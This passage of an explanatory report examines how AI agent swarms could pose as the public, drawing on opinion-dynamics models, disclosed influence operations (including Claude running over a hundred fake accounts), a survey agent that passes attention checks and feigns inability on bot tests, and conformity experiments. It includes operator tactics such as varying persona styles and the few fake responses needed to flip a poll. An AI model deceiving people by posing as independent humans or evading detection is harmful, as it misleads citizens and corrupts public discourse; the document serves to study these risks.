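Hegselmann, in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (2014), simulated 50 ordinary members with between 1 and 50 "radicals" whose opinions were fixed at 0.9. For some values of ε, adding radicals reduced the number of converts. A likely reason is that a large group of radicals pulls the members closest to it upward so fast that they lose contact with members whose opinions are lower, and the radicals then can't influence those members even indirectly. He ran each combination only once, from one evenly spaced set of opinions, so the exact pattern may not be robust. But Glass and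 Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, also found many cases in which the most successful stubborn group was neither very large nor very extreme.

An operator can also shift the agents' opinions as the residents' opinions shift, though the agents are then no longer fixed voices. If all the residents start at 0.40 and the agents always stay 0.15 ahead of them, the residents rise by 0.0075 a round and reach 0.85 after 60 rounds. Agents that started at 1 would not have moved the residents at all.

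The evidence on whether people listen this way is mixed. Starnini and colleagues describe one experiment in which people stated opinions over several rounds. They most often kept their opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted someone else's. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people and hardly at all on how far apart their opinions were, which counts against bounded confidence. In another experiment, on wealth redistribution, people converged more with those they felt close to, which supports bounded confidence. Experiments have not reliably found that people move away from views they dislike.

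### When a minority overturned a convention

In all these models, a small group can shift opinion at least somewhat. A social convention might instead hold firm until a minority reaches a certain size, and then change. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. The software repeatedly paired people at random and always showed them the same photograph of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Both earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a name. Then the researchers' confederates, whom the players couldn't tell apart from other participants, all began typing the same new name and stuck to it.

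In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31% of the members, and 72% to 100% of the other players switched. In one case, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A simple rule, that players use the name they have met most often in their last dozen or so encounters, predicted about 80% of their choices. A small minority's name seldom makes up the majority of anyone's recent encounters, and people who switch to it soon meet the old name again and go back. In simulations of this rule with a memory of 12 encounters, the convention switched to the minority's name once the minority reached 24.2%.

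Our five agents are far below that. This rule predicts that they will achieve almost nothing, whereas averaging without anchors predicts that they will eventually convert everyone. But someone who can create accounts cheaply could run more than five agents. With 95 residents on the forum, 32 agents would make up a quarter of the accounts.

There are good reasons not to apply the well-known 25% figure to political beliefs. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer one name to another. In simulations reported in Centola and colleagues' supplementary materials, a minority of less than 10% is enough if people like the new option twice as much as the old one. Longer memories raise the threshold, to about 40% when people remember 100 encounters. The content of a belief may also matter. According to *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a smaller committed minority can overturn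 the mainstream in models of linked beliefs if the minority's beliefs fit together well, because converts are slower to give them up. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value and that emotional commitment to existing behaviour would add resistance.

The payments matter even more. A player who typed "Mary" to earn ten cents had not formed a belief about the face. Someone who opposes abortion gets no such reward for matching a stranger's view, and can vote against everyone they know in a secret ballot without being punished for it. The experiment may be better evidence of what people are willing to say in public than of what they believe. Forum users do benefit from following norms about which opinions are acceptable or how rudely they may put them. A minority of agents might therefore stop people from voicing an opinion that they still hold.

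### What has to be measured on people

Choosing between these models is partly a matter of measuring a few quantities. For the anchored forum, let g be the weight that residents give to their first opinion and e the agents' share of what residents read. The average then settles at

m = [g × 0.40 + (1 − g)e × 1] ÷ [g + (1 − g)e].

This is a weighted average of the residents' first opinion and the agents' opinion, with weights g and (1 − g)e. The table gives the result for a few values.

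| Weight on first opinion (g) | Agents supply 1% of reading | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Anchoring makes the largest difference, but artificial agents are a poor substitute for people in measuring it. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's formula to groups of five language-model agents that discussed an invented person. Depending on the model, the agents gave on average only 2 to 18% of their weight to their first opinion. Residents who behaved like that would end up between 0.51 and 0.82, so a simulation built from such agents could predict a majority for cars where real residents would barely move. People may well hold opinions about an invented person just as loosely, but they probably hold on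 more firmly to their opinions about abortion.

Exposure to a group of accounts depends on how much they post and how feeds rank their posts, rather than on how many accounts there are. Five accounts out of 100 can easily write a fifth of the posts, and a ranking algorithm can show those posts to everyone or to nobody. With half-anchored residents, raising the five accounts' share of what residents read from 5% to 20% moves the average opinion from 0.43 to 0.50, enough to turn a clear lead for closing the street into a tie.

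The formulas also assume that residents treat the five agents as five separate opinions. If residents realise that one person runs all five and treat them as one voice, the agents' share of influence falls to about 1%, and with half-anchored residents their effect shrinks to roughly a fifth of what it was. People also don't simply add up what they see. Starnini and colleagues review social media studies which found that repeated exposures make people more likely to pass something on, but that treating each exposure as independent overestimates how far it spreads. It also matters who else speaks up. Solomon Asch found in the 1950s that a single dissenter greatly weakens a majority's influence on a person.

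Whoever runs the agents can do little about how firmly residents hold their first opinions, but can expose residents to the agents' views more often by posting more. The operator can also give the five accounts different names, habits and writing styles so that they seem to belong to different people.

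## How could AI agents pose as the public?

Running five thousand fake accounts used to take an office full of staff, which kept most fake crowds small or repetitive. Schroeder and colleagues argue that language-model agents remove this limit. By late 2026, AI companies had caught many groups using language models to write as invented people, but those groups still relied heavily on human staff, and most of their posts reached almost nobody. Mass-produced text may do more damage in an opinion poll or a public consultation, where somebody has to count or read every response.

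### From botnets to swarms

A botnet is a set of accounts that one operator runs together, usually with software. In older botnets, the accounts post much the same text on a schedule, and the burst of activity makes a platform's ranking algorithm treat the topic as popular. The repetition also makes these botnets fairly easy to catch, because hundreds of unconnected people rarely post the same sentence in the same minute.

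Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm by five features:

- Its agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They work towards shared aims while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to what people and platforms do.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

On the town forum, the baker would remember in June what Tomas said in March. A nurse and a student would each argue for cars in their own way, and all three would drop the point about deliveries if nobody responded to it. The same characters might also appear in the town's Facebook group.

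The article lists five technical advances that would let AI agents pose as the public. Agents can coordinate among themselves with only occasional central instructions, so one operator could direct thousands of personas. They can map who talks to whom and choose which communities to join. They can use slang, photographs and irregular posting times to evade detectors that look for copied behaviour. They can test many versions of a message and spread the one that works. They can also run continuously, so they can belong to a community for years before an operator uses them to promote anything.

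Researchers have demonstrated most of these abilities separately, but the combination is largely a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms with enough feedback might run millions of small experiments to test messages. This claim deserves particular caution because a swarm could write a million versions of a post overnight but would still need people to read them. If one version drew replies from 1% of the people who saw it and another from 1.2%, an operator would need roughly 40,000 views of each to tell them apart reliably.

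### Which harms are documented

Schroeder and colleagues treat AI-supported election interference as a fact, citing deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, as well as fabricated news outlets. They also say a pro-Kremlin network is already flooding the web with pages apparently meant for chatbots to learn from. None of these examples is a swarm as they define it, and they call the paths from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims that may materialize", especially on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check where posts come from.

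AI agents could pose as the public mainly by creating synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. Agents could post the same view among cyclists, shopkeepers and parents, worded as each group would put it, and like one another's posts. A resident who visits all three groups would conclude that people with little in common had reached the same view separately. Agreement across different groups is much stronger evidence than agreement among many members of one group, so faking it is more persuasive. If residents then repeat the view, later readers will see real people endorsing it, and those endorsements would remain even if every fake account were detected and removed.

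This can happen only if people see the posts, believe the accounts belong to independent strangers, and care what strangers think. Experiments on how people react to crowds of agents are relevant to the last two conditions. The operations described below help show how many people see the posts.

Distrust could spread even if swarms were unconvincing or did not exist. Someone who believes that half of a forum is artificial may stop reading it, or may dismiss a real neighbour as a bot. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators might therefore welcome exposure. They expect some users to retreat into private groups and others to rely on signs of status, such as follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary citizens. They acknowledge that the effects are uncertain, since private groups can be more civil and provide more context,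 and a return to accountable news outlets might be an improvement. Platform owners have mixed incentives, because they lose money if people leave, but fake accounts raise the activity figures they use to sell advertising.

In the article's most extreme scenario, swarms of AI agents spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until the public accepts a postponed election. The article gives no evidence that a swarm has done anything like this. Politicians can cast doubt on an election themselves, to a far larger audience, and the article describes domestic political elites as major drivers of disinformation.

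### The Russian operation of 2016

The best-measured case of fake accounts posing as the public predates modern language models. Before the 2016 US presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, posed as Americans on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues, who use this campaign as their baseline, report that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Those figures imply that the average person in the 1% saw about 230 times as much of the material as the average person outside it.

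The underlying study, which Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, combined Twitter data with repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans. The heavily exposed people were mostly strong Republicans, already likely to vote for the candidate the operation favoured. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. The study covered only one platform and can't exclude a small effect. It also didn't measure general distrust, which Schroeder and colleagues say was one of the operation's aims.

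They read the case as an example of what human operators couldn't do cheaply or quickly. But the operation's main problem was its audience, not a shortage of text. Its posts went to people who already agreed with them and who were reading much more from politicians and journalists. Ten times as many posts might only have meant more reading for the same 1%. AI would have to change who sees the material, which is the purpose of the second advance in the swarm argument, choosing which communities to join. Studies of recent operations should therefore check whether they reached people outside their own circle.

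### Who has run AI personas so far

AI companies can see what their customers type, which gives them an unusual view of how propagandists work. In May 2024, OpenAI published an early set of cases, including an Israeli operation that used the company's models to write comments and invent biographies for fake accounts. Every operation in the set mixed AI-written material with human work. According to Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, said AI helped the operations produce more content and translate it but didn't solve the problem of distributing it. That July, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm with 968 accounts on X, many of which posed as Americans. The operators used AI-enhanced software to create the personas.

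The closest known case to a swarm came a year later. Anthropic banned a customer who sold political influence as a service and had used Claude to run more than a hundred Facebook and X accounts for several clients. Claude wrote posts and decided when and how the accounts should comment, like or share, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The accounts posted moderate messages and aimed for steady contact with real users instead of trying to go viral. The operation had several of the five features. People still chose the clients and the narratives, but Claude made the small decisions that would otherwise have taken up most of a worker's day.

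Such services are also sold openly. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reports that Doublespeed, a start-up funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, offered clients coordinated action across thousands of accounts. This shows that a supplier exists, but the company's sales pitch is poor evidence of what its product can do.

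Most operations in the 2026 reports were less automated. A typical user asked ChatGPT for a batch of comments, which then appeared under different names. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day and for staff to send daily progress updates. In another case, the user worked from a manager's written edits. The largest operation, apparently run by Chinese law enforcement, had at least hundreds of staff, and one member claimed that 300 people worked on it in a single province.

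Some operators want accounts that last. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts whose users posed as Americans worried about electricity prices and data centres. An internal report recommended building believable personas around everyday life before using them for politics, and keeping backup accounts in case the platform intervened. The users also asked for code to automate logins and interactions. Their plans somewhat resembled a swarm, but most of the posts drew little or no response.

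### How far the posts travelled

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far their material spreads. Category 1 activity stays within one community on one platform, Category 3 activity reaches several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 activity reaches mainstream media.

| Operation in OpenAI's 2026 reports | Main disguise | Observed reach | Category |
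|---|---|---|---|
| China: US data centres and tariffs | Ordinary social media users | Little or no engagement on most posts | 1 |
| Russia: the Rybar network | Unconnected X and Telegram users | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch | 3 |
| Argentina: defence of an accused cult leader | Facebook users and pages | Single-digit engagement on typical posts; articles in regional news outlets | 4 |
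| Russia: geopolitics in Africa | A scholar who appears not to exist, and local news pages | Articles on African news sites; little impact on social media | 4 |
| Russia: Latin America | A research centre | Fact-checks and official denials of some claims | 5 |

The Rybar network's tweets come close to being an experiment on how much an account's existing audience matters. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The account with the most views had more than 600,000 followers, while the one with the fewest views had 827. The tweets were worded differently, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it is hard to believe that wording explains a gap in views of more than 2,600 to one, and the existing audience mattered far more than anything the model added.

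The Chinese operator recorded similar results on a larger scale. By its own count, it made more than 50,000 posts across over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) passed the modest threshold of 300 shares or comments. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found from its campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister, had single-digit views. The operator also recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the surviving posts may make the campaign look less successful than it was.

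Influence operations spread further when they persuaded editors to publish their material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an operation run from Iran that used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and midsize outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The same operation's batches of social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. A fake journalist who can reach an outlet's readers seems to be more useful to a propagandist than a large number of fake commenters.

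The Russian operation in Latin America went further still, but used AI-written propaganda sparingly. Its fake persona controlled a "Social Research Center" whose local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, but they mostly asked it for internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It was the first operation OpenAI disrupted that it rated in Category 5.

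Borrowing experts' reputations can serve the same purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the "International Burke Institute", which describes itself as an expert community in Israel. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website listed one expert who didn't know it was using her name and others who had died before the institute was founded. The institute denied that it was illegitimate.

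The Breakout Scale puts an operation in Category 4 if its material reaches mainstream media, so it would rate fake journalists higher than fake commenters even if neither changed anyone's mind. Views and shares don't show whether people changed their beliefs either, and none of these company reports includes the kind of survey that let researchers look for changes of opinion after 2016.

The companies also see only some of the operations. OpenAI can't monitor someone who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers, and the Chinese police unit relied mainly on such models. A very good swarm might escape everyone's notice, so the reports can't rule out that a successful one exists. They do show that well-funded, experienced operators had language models for more than two years and still struggled to find an audience.

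### What agents do when nobody directs them

An operator who didn't have to pay human managers would be much closer to running a swarm. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can coordinate a campaign by themselves. They built an artificial social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election.

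The researchers varied what the ten campaigners knew. In one version they shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In another they also received a list of their teammates. In the most organised version they met every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had performed and agreed on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| | Shared goal only | Teammates known | Group strategy |
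|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' reposts that promoted one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Diversity of the audience (higher = more varied) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Giving agents a list of their teammates' names increased cohesion almost as much as holding regular strategy meetings. Agents that knew their teammates noticed which posts were doing well, then copied and reposted them without being told to. An operator might therefore need to supply very little organisation, which supports the first advance in the swarm argument.

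Better coordination got the campaigners more reposts, but they still got about one comment for every three posts, and their audience became no more varied. This resembles 2016, when a small circle received most of the material. The hashtag spread faster among opponents in the most organised version, but Orlando and colleagues caution that using a hashtag doesn't imply agreement, since people also use hashtags to argue.

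The result is also slight evidence against the idea that swarms will be hard to detect. Posts by the ordinary users had a similarity of only about 0.62, so the campaigners stood out, and organisation made the campaigners more alike. Nobody had told them to hide, as a careful operator would. But repeating a message often enough to make it seem popular makes it harder to vary it enough to look independent.

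The campaigners and their audience were all artificial agents. A language model playing a sceptical voter may be much more willing to repost than a real sceptical voter, and campaigners made up a fifth of the population, a far larger share than in any known operation on a large platform. The findings about how the campaigners organised themselves are therefore more useful than those about how the audience responded.

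### When only one person has to read it

Harassment can work without an audience beyond its target. A thousand abusive messages with one view each fail as propaganda, but they may drive someone out of public life if that person reads them all. Schroeder and colleagues worry that agents could attack a journalist or politician from many directions at once, adjusting to the target's replies, while the attack looks like spontaneous anger.

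A member of the Chinese police operation described using more than 50 fake accounts against a single pro-Taiwan account on X, and filing thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo to trigger the platform's automatic penalties. In November 2025 OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name showed impostor accounts first. The operators also circulated a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for another dissident, Jie Lijian, who was alive. Independent reporting confirms that such posts spread in 2023.

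According to the operator, some targets posted less or stopped entirely. The operator was reporting to superiors and had reason to exaggerate, and at least three of the targeted accounts were still active at the end of that month. The campaign also combined online abuse with threats to people's families and visits by officers, so it is impossible to say how much its AI tools contributed. Still, OpenAI took these claims of success more seriously than those about any other part of the operation. The general public mostly ignored the operation's attempts to sway it.

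### Artificial people in opinion polls

Pollsters look for respondents, so anyone who wants to mislead them doesn't have to compete for attention. Many online polls draw on panels that people join for small payments. The companies that run these panels try to catch careless or automated answers with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick "strongly disagree" on a particular line.

The political scientist Sean Westwood tested these defences in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. He built an agent that received a persona, remembered its earlier answers and filled in surveys unaided. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When questions tried to detect machines by setting tasks that are easy for a machine and hard for most people, the agent acted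 as if it couldn't do them. Its written answers matched its persona's level of education.

Very few such respondents can change the headline of a close poll. If a poll has n respondents and one candidate leads by a share m of them, the number of fake supporters needed to erase the lead is

n × m.

In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead amounts to 30 respondents (1,500 × 0.02), so about 30 fake responses from AI agents could erase it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few are needed partly because a two-point lead is already within the margin of error. Turning that lead into an eight-point deficit would take about 160 fake responses, which would cost about $8. Weighting can increase the effect. Pollsters give extra weight to groups that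 rarely answer surveys, so an agent that claims to be a young man without a degree may count as several people.

Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many agents are answering surveys. To skew a poll, someone would also have to get many accounts past a panel's identity checks, and a poll that disagreed with all the others would attract suspicion. Panels that recruit people by writing to randomly chosen addresses are harder to enter than panels anyone can join.

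Money may be a more common motive than politics. Using an agent to answer a survey is profitable if it costs five cents and the survey pays a dollar or more, and someone doing this for the money has no reason to care about the result. The agents' answers would still be biased if they drifted from their personas towards the model prior. Politicians use polls to judge what the public will accept, so this bias could shift their decisions without anyone intending it.

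### Artificial letters to agencies and legislators

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider the significant points in them. Anyone can comment, and the agency generally doesn't check who they are.

People were submitting fake public comments on a large scale before language models could write competent letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2021 the New York attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted about 8.5 million against the existing rules, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to it. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit another 7.7 million in support of them. Much of the text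 was repetitive, which helped investigators sort it.

Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed in 2019 that a language model could remove that clue. He used GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through the federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. People he asked to distinguish the generated comments from real ones did no better than chance. He then told the officials what he had done so they could discard the generated comments.

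Legislators are vulnerable in a similar way. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The response rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. A reply shows that an office took the email for a constituent's, but not that anybody's vote changed.

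The Chinese plan against Takaichi included using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to Japanese politicians about her stance on immigration. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan. The campaign went ahead without it and covered immigration, but OpenAI gives no evidence that anyone sent the complaints.

An agency is supposed to weigh arguments and evidence rather than count the people on each side, so a million copies of a bad argument should carry no more weight than one copy. But someone still has to find the good arguments among the copies, and a model can produce thousands of different arguments that each need an answer. A member of parliament has more reason to count letters, because forty letters about a bus route appear to come from forty voters.

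A letter that a model wrote can still express a real person's view. A resident who struggles with written English might ask a chatbot to explain to the council why she needs the bus, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that such tools, used openly, could bring more people into politics. The councillor needs to know whether she exists and holds that view, but he can no longer tell from the letter's style.

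## Do people follow a crowd of AI agents?

A large number of letters or posts can mislead readers only if they give weight to how many there are. To test whether people do this with AI agents, researchers have put people in groups with agents and recorded whose views changed. In the laboratory, people shift their views towards the agents', more on questions of fact than on questions of policy, and sometimes even after being told that the agents are machines. The field evidence comes from Reddit and covers only small gifts and single comments, so it can't show how a crowd of agents would affect a real political community.

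### One person facing several agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss social issues with either a single agent or a group of agents, and kept the content of the conversation the same. The groups made people feel more pressure to agree and shifted their opinions further than a single agent did.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied how far the agents agreed with one another. Their 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each joined group chats with three agents running on GPT-4o, once about a factual claim and once about a question of values. There were three versions of the chat:

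- **Majority:** all three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- **Minority:** one agent opposed the participant and two gave support.
- **Spreading dissent:** the chat began like the minority version, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other, so all three agents were opponents by the last of four rounds.

On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents were opponents from the start. These changes were 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than with spreading dissent, depending on the round. A lone dissenter changed opinions least. Spreading dissent mainly affected confidence, which ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than with a lone dissenter. Seeing agents change their minds one by one can feel like seeing evidence build up, even if no one has added any. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

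The opinion-change figures count movement in either direction, including by some participants who became firmer in their original view. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the difference between the majority and spreading-dissent versions narrowly missed statistical significance. People who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it, so an operator who wants a unanimous crowd has to keep it from sounding rehearsed.

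These participants knew they were talking to AI, as did the 72 Heidelberg students in *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026). The students answered general-knowledge and economic policy questions alone, then again after seeing the unanimous answers of three bots. The bots had faces and nicknames, but their answers came from fixed rules rather than a language model. On factual questions, the students switched to the bots' answer in 63% of the cases where they could, after subtracting the rate at which they switched away from it. On policy questions, they moved 23% of the way towards the bots' answer. That answer was at most two steps away on a five-step scale, so they moved half a step at most.

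The gap between facts and policy makes sense because the students earned money for correct factual answers, so copying was reasonable if they thought the bots knew more. Students who had done worse alone copied more. But the study had no control group that answered twice without seeing bots, and students had only half as long to answer the second time. Some of the changes in their answers may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

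### Groups that are partly artificial

People on a forum also influence one another and may influence the agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a description game. Each group had 24 members, a mix of Chinese university students and agents all running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract shape made of seven flat pieces. Both partners described it in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the students more money. The students knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

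The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity in meaning between all members' final descriptions, where 1 means they were all the same.

| Agents in the group | People | Final agreement | Compared with people only | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23.1% | People |
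| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4% | People |

Three agents mostly adopted the people's way of describing the shape and seem to have helped them settle on it. Eight or twelve agents made agreement harder, because neither the people nor the agents fully adapted to the other. With eighteen agents, the group agreed again, but on the agents' way of describing the shape. Typical words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, but "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with eighteen, where comparisons with real things had almost disappeared.

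Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their shared starting wording and their persistence. All the agents ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than the students' were. A student who met three agents in a row might read about triangles three times, even though the agents had not coordinated. The agents also changed their descriptions less from round to round, whereas the students adapted a good deal in the first 20 rounds, so the two groups tended to converge near where the agents had started.

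The researchers tested persistence by changing the instructions to the eight agents in the one-third group. Telling the agents to keep their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6%, but their influence on the ideas in the final descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence on the words. Telling them to imitate their partners left agreement about the same, and they lost much of their influence on ideas. The researchers also replaced the model with a smaller one that couldn't keep its descriptions consistent. Agents still made up a third of the group, but they no longer pushed it steadily in one direction, and agreement rose to 0.725.

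The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the researchers ran only one group of 24 for each share of agents. The members of a group had influenced one another for 40 rounds, so they aren't 24 independent observations, and another group with eight agents might have settled down sooner. The finding that people moved further than agents is better supported, because it held in all three groups with a larger share of agents.

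Like Centola and colleagues' naming game, the description game is a limited guide to political disputes, because the players earned money by matching and had no stake in the answer. The result about wording seems most likely to carry over. Agents built on the same model may describe the street plan in similar terms, and residents could pick up those terms without changing sides.

By contrast, a second experiment found more agreement in mixed groups than in groups of people alone. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, filled a grid of 25 positions with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one they thought the group would most likely accept and rewrote it. Polarisation, measured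 as the variance of the opinions, ended at 0.45 when all the participants were people and at 0.20 when half were agents running on Grok 4 Fast.

The lower polarisation may not show that agents calm a dispute, because the researchers ran each of those two networks only once. They ran the version with only agents 21 times, and its results imply that a single run typically differed from the average by about 0.3. If networks with people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be chance. The mixed network also lost the statements denying that red meat causes these diseases.

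### When the agent is right

Following an agent makes sense if the agent is more accurate than one's peers. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement, such as one about immigration or inflation, then saw three responses and could revise their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from an agent that had been told whether the statement was true, drew on a database of news articles and adapted its style to the reader.

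People who saw the agent's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The effect held before and after the election and for true and false statements. The agent argued in a single message rather than a conversation, so the experiment was closer to how people meet strangers on social media than the one-to-one persuasion experiments are.

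Participants also chose which accounts to follow. In each of three rounds, they had to follow three of the six accounts on display, so someone choosing at random would follow the agent at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Only 70% of participants did, which doesn't show a strong preference for the agent. However, 38% followed it in all three rounds and 30% never did, while random choice would put 12.5% in each group. Some people apparently trusted the agent consistently while others avoided it.

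Proma and colleagues also report that people who had an agent followed more accurate human peers, whose average error was 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group. Their method probably exaggerates this difference, because the average excludes the most accurate account each person followed. This removed the agent for people who followed it, but in the control group it removed the best human peer, leaving only the less accurate ones.

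The experiment shows that an agent can improve people's beliefs when someone has given it the right answer. The researchers warn that the same design might also persuade people of a false answer.

### Awards from bots

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave public awards worth a dollar each to Reddit users who had recently written a post or comment on a non-sensitive topic. Unlike experiment participants who have agreed to pay attention, these users could ignore the awards. Each award came from either an apparently human account or one whose message began "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery. Including a control group that got no award, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

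No award made people post more over the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them post less, but this may be due to chance. The strongest such result had a p-value of 0.009, and a simple correction for comparing eight kinds of award with the control group raises that to about 0.07. The clearest finding was that recipients were more likely to reply privately to the apparently human account than to the bot.

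An earlier experiment found that Reddit awards did encourage people to contribute. It used anonymous awards and a larger sample in each condition, and Reddit has since changed its award system, so Oda and colleagues can't tell whether the results differed because of the bots or the awards themselves. Their messages were also fixed sentences of at most 100 characters. The result is evidence against the idea that any friendly nudge from an account changes behaviour, but it provides little evidence about agents that can argue.

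### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that argued with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of nearly four million where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Nobody told the users that AI had written the comments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short summary of its results, describes three kinds of comment. Generic comments responded only to the post. For personalised comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas, which wrote in the community's style. For each post, the software generated 16 drafts, had a language model pick the best one in a knockout tournament,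 and posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-style ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers concluded that language models could surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". There are several reasons to doubt that the experiment supports so strong a claim:

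- The agents commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478, because the rest were later deleted. The agents also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. The summary doesn't say whether the human comments went through the same two filters.
- Across the whole project, the accounts won 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. That is 7.7%, still well above 3%, although the two counts aren't strictly comparable.
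- A delta costs nothing to give and can acknowledge a good point. It doesn't show that the poster still held the new view a week later, and people who ask strangers to change their minds are unusually open to persuasion.
- The researchers couldn't confirm that every poster was human, as community members pointed out.

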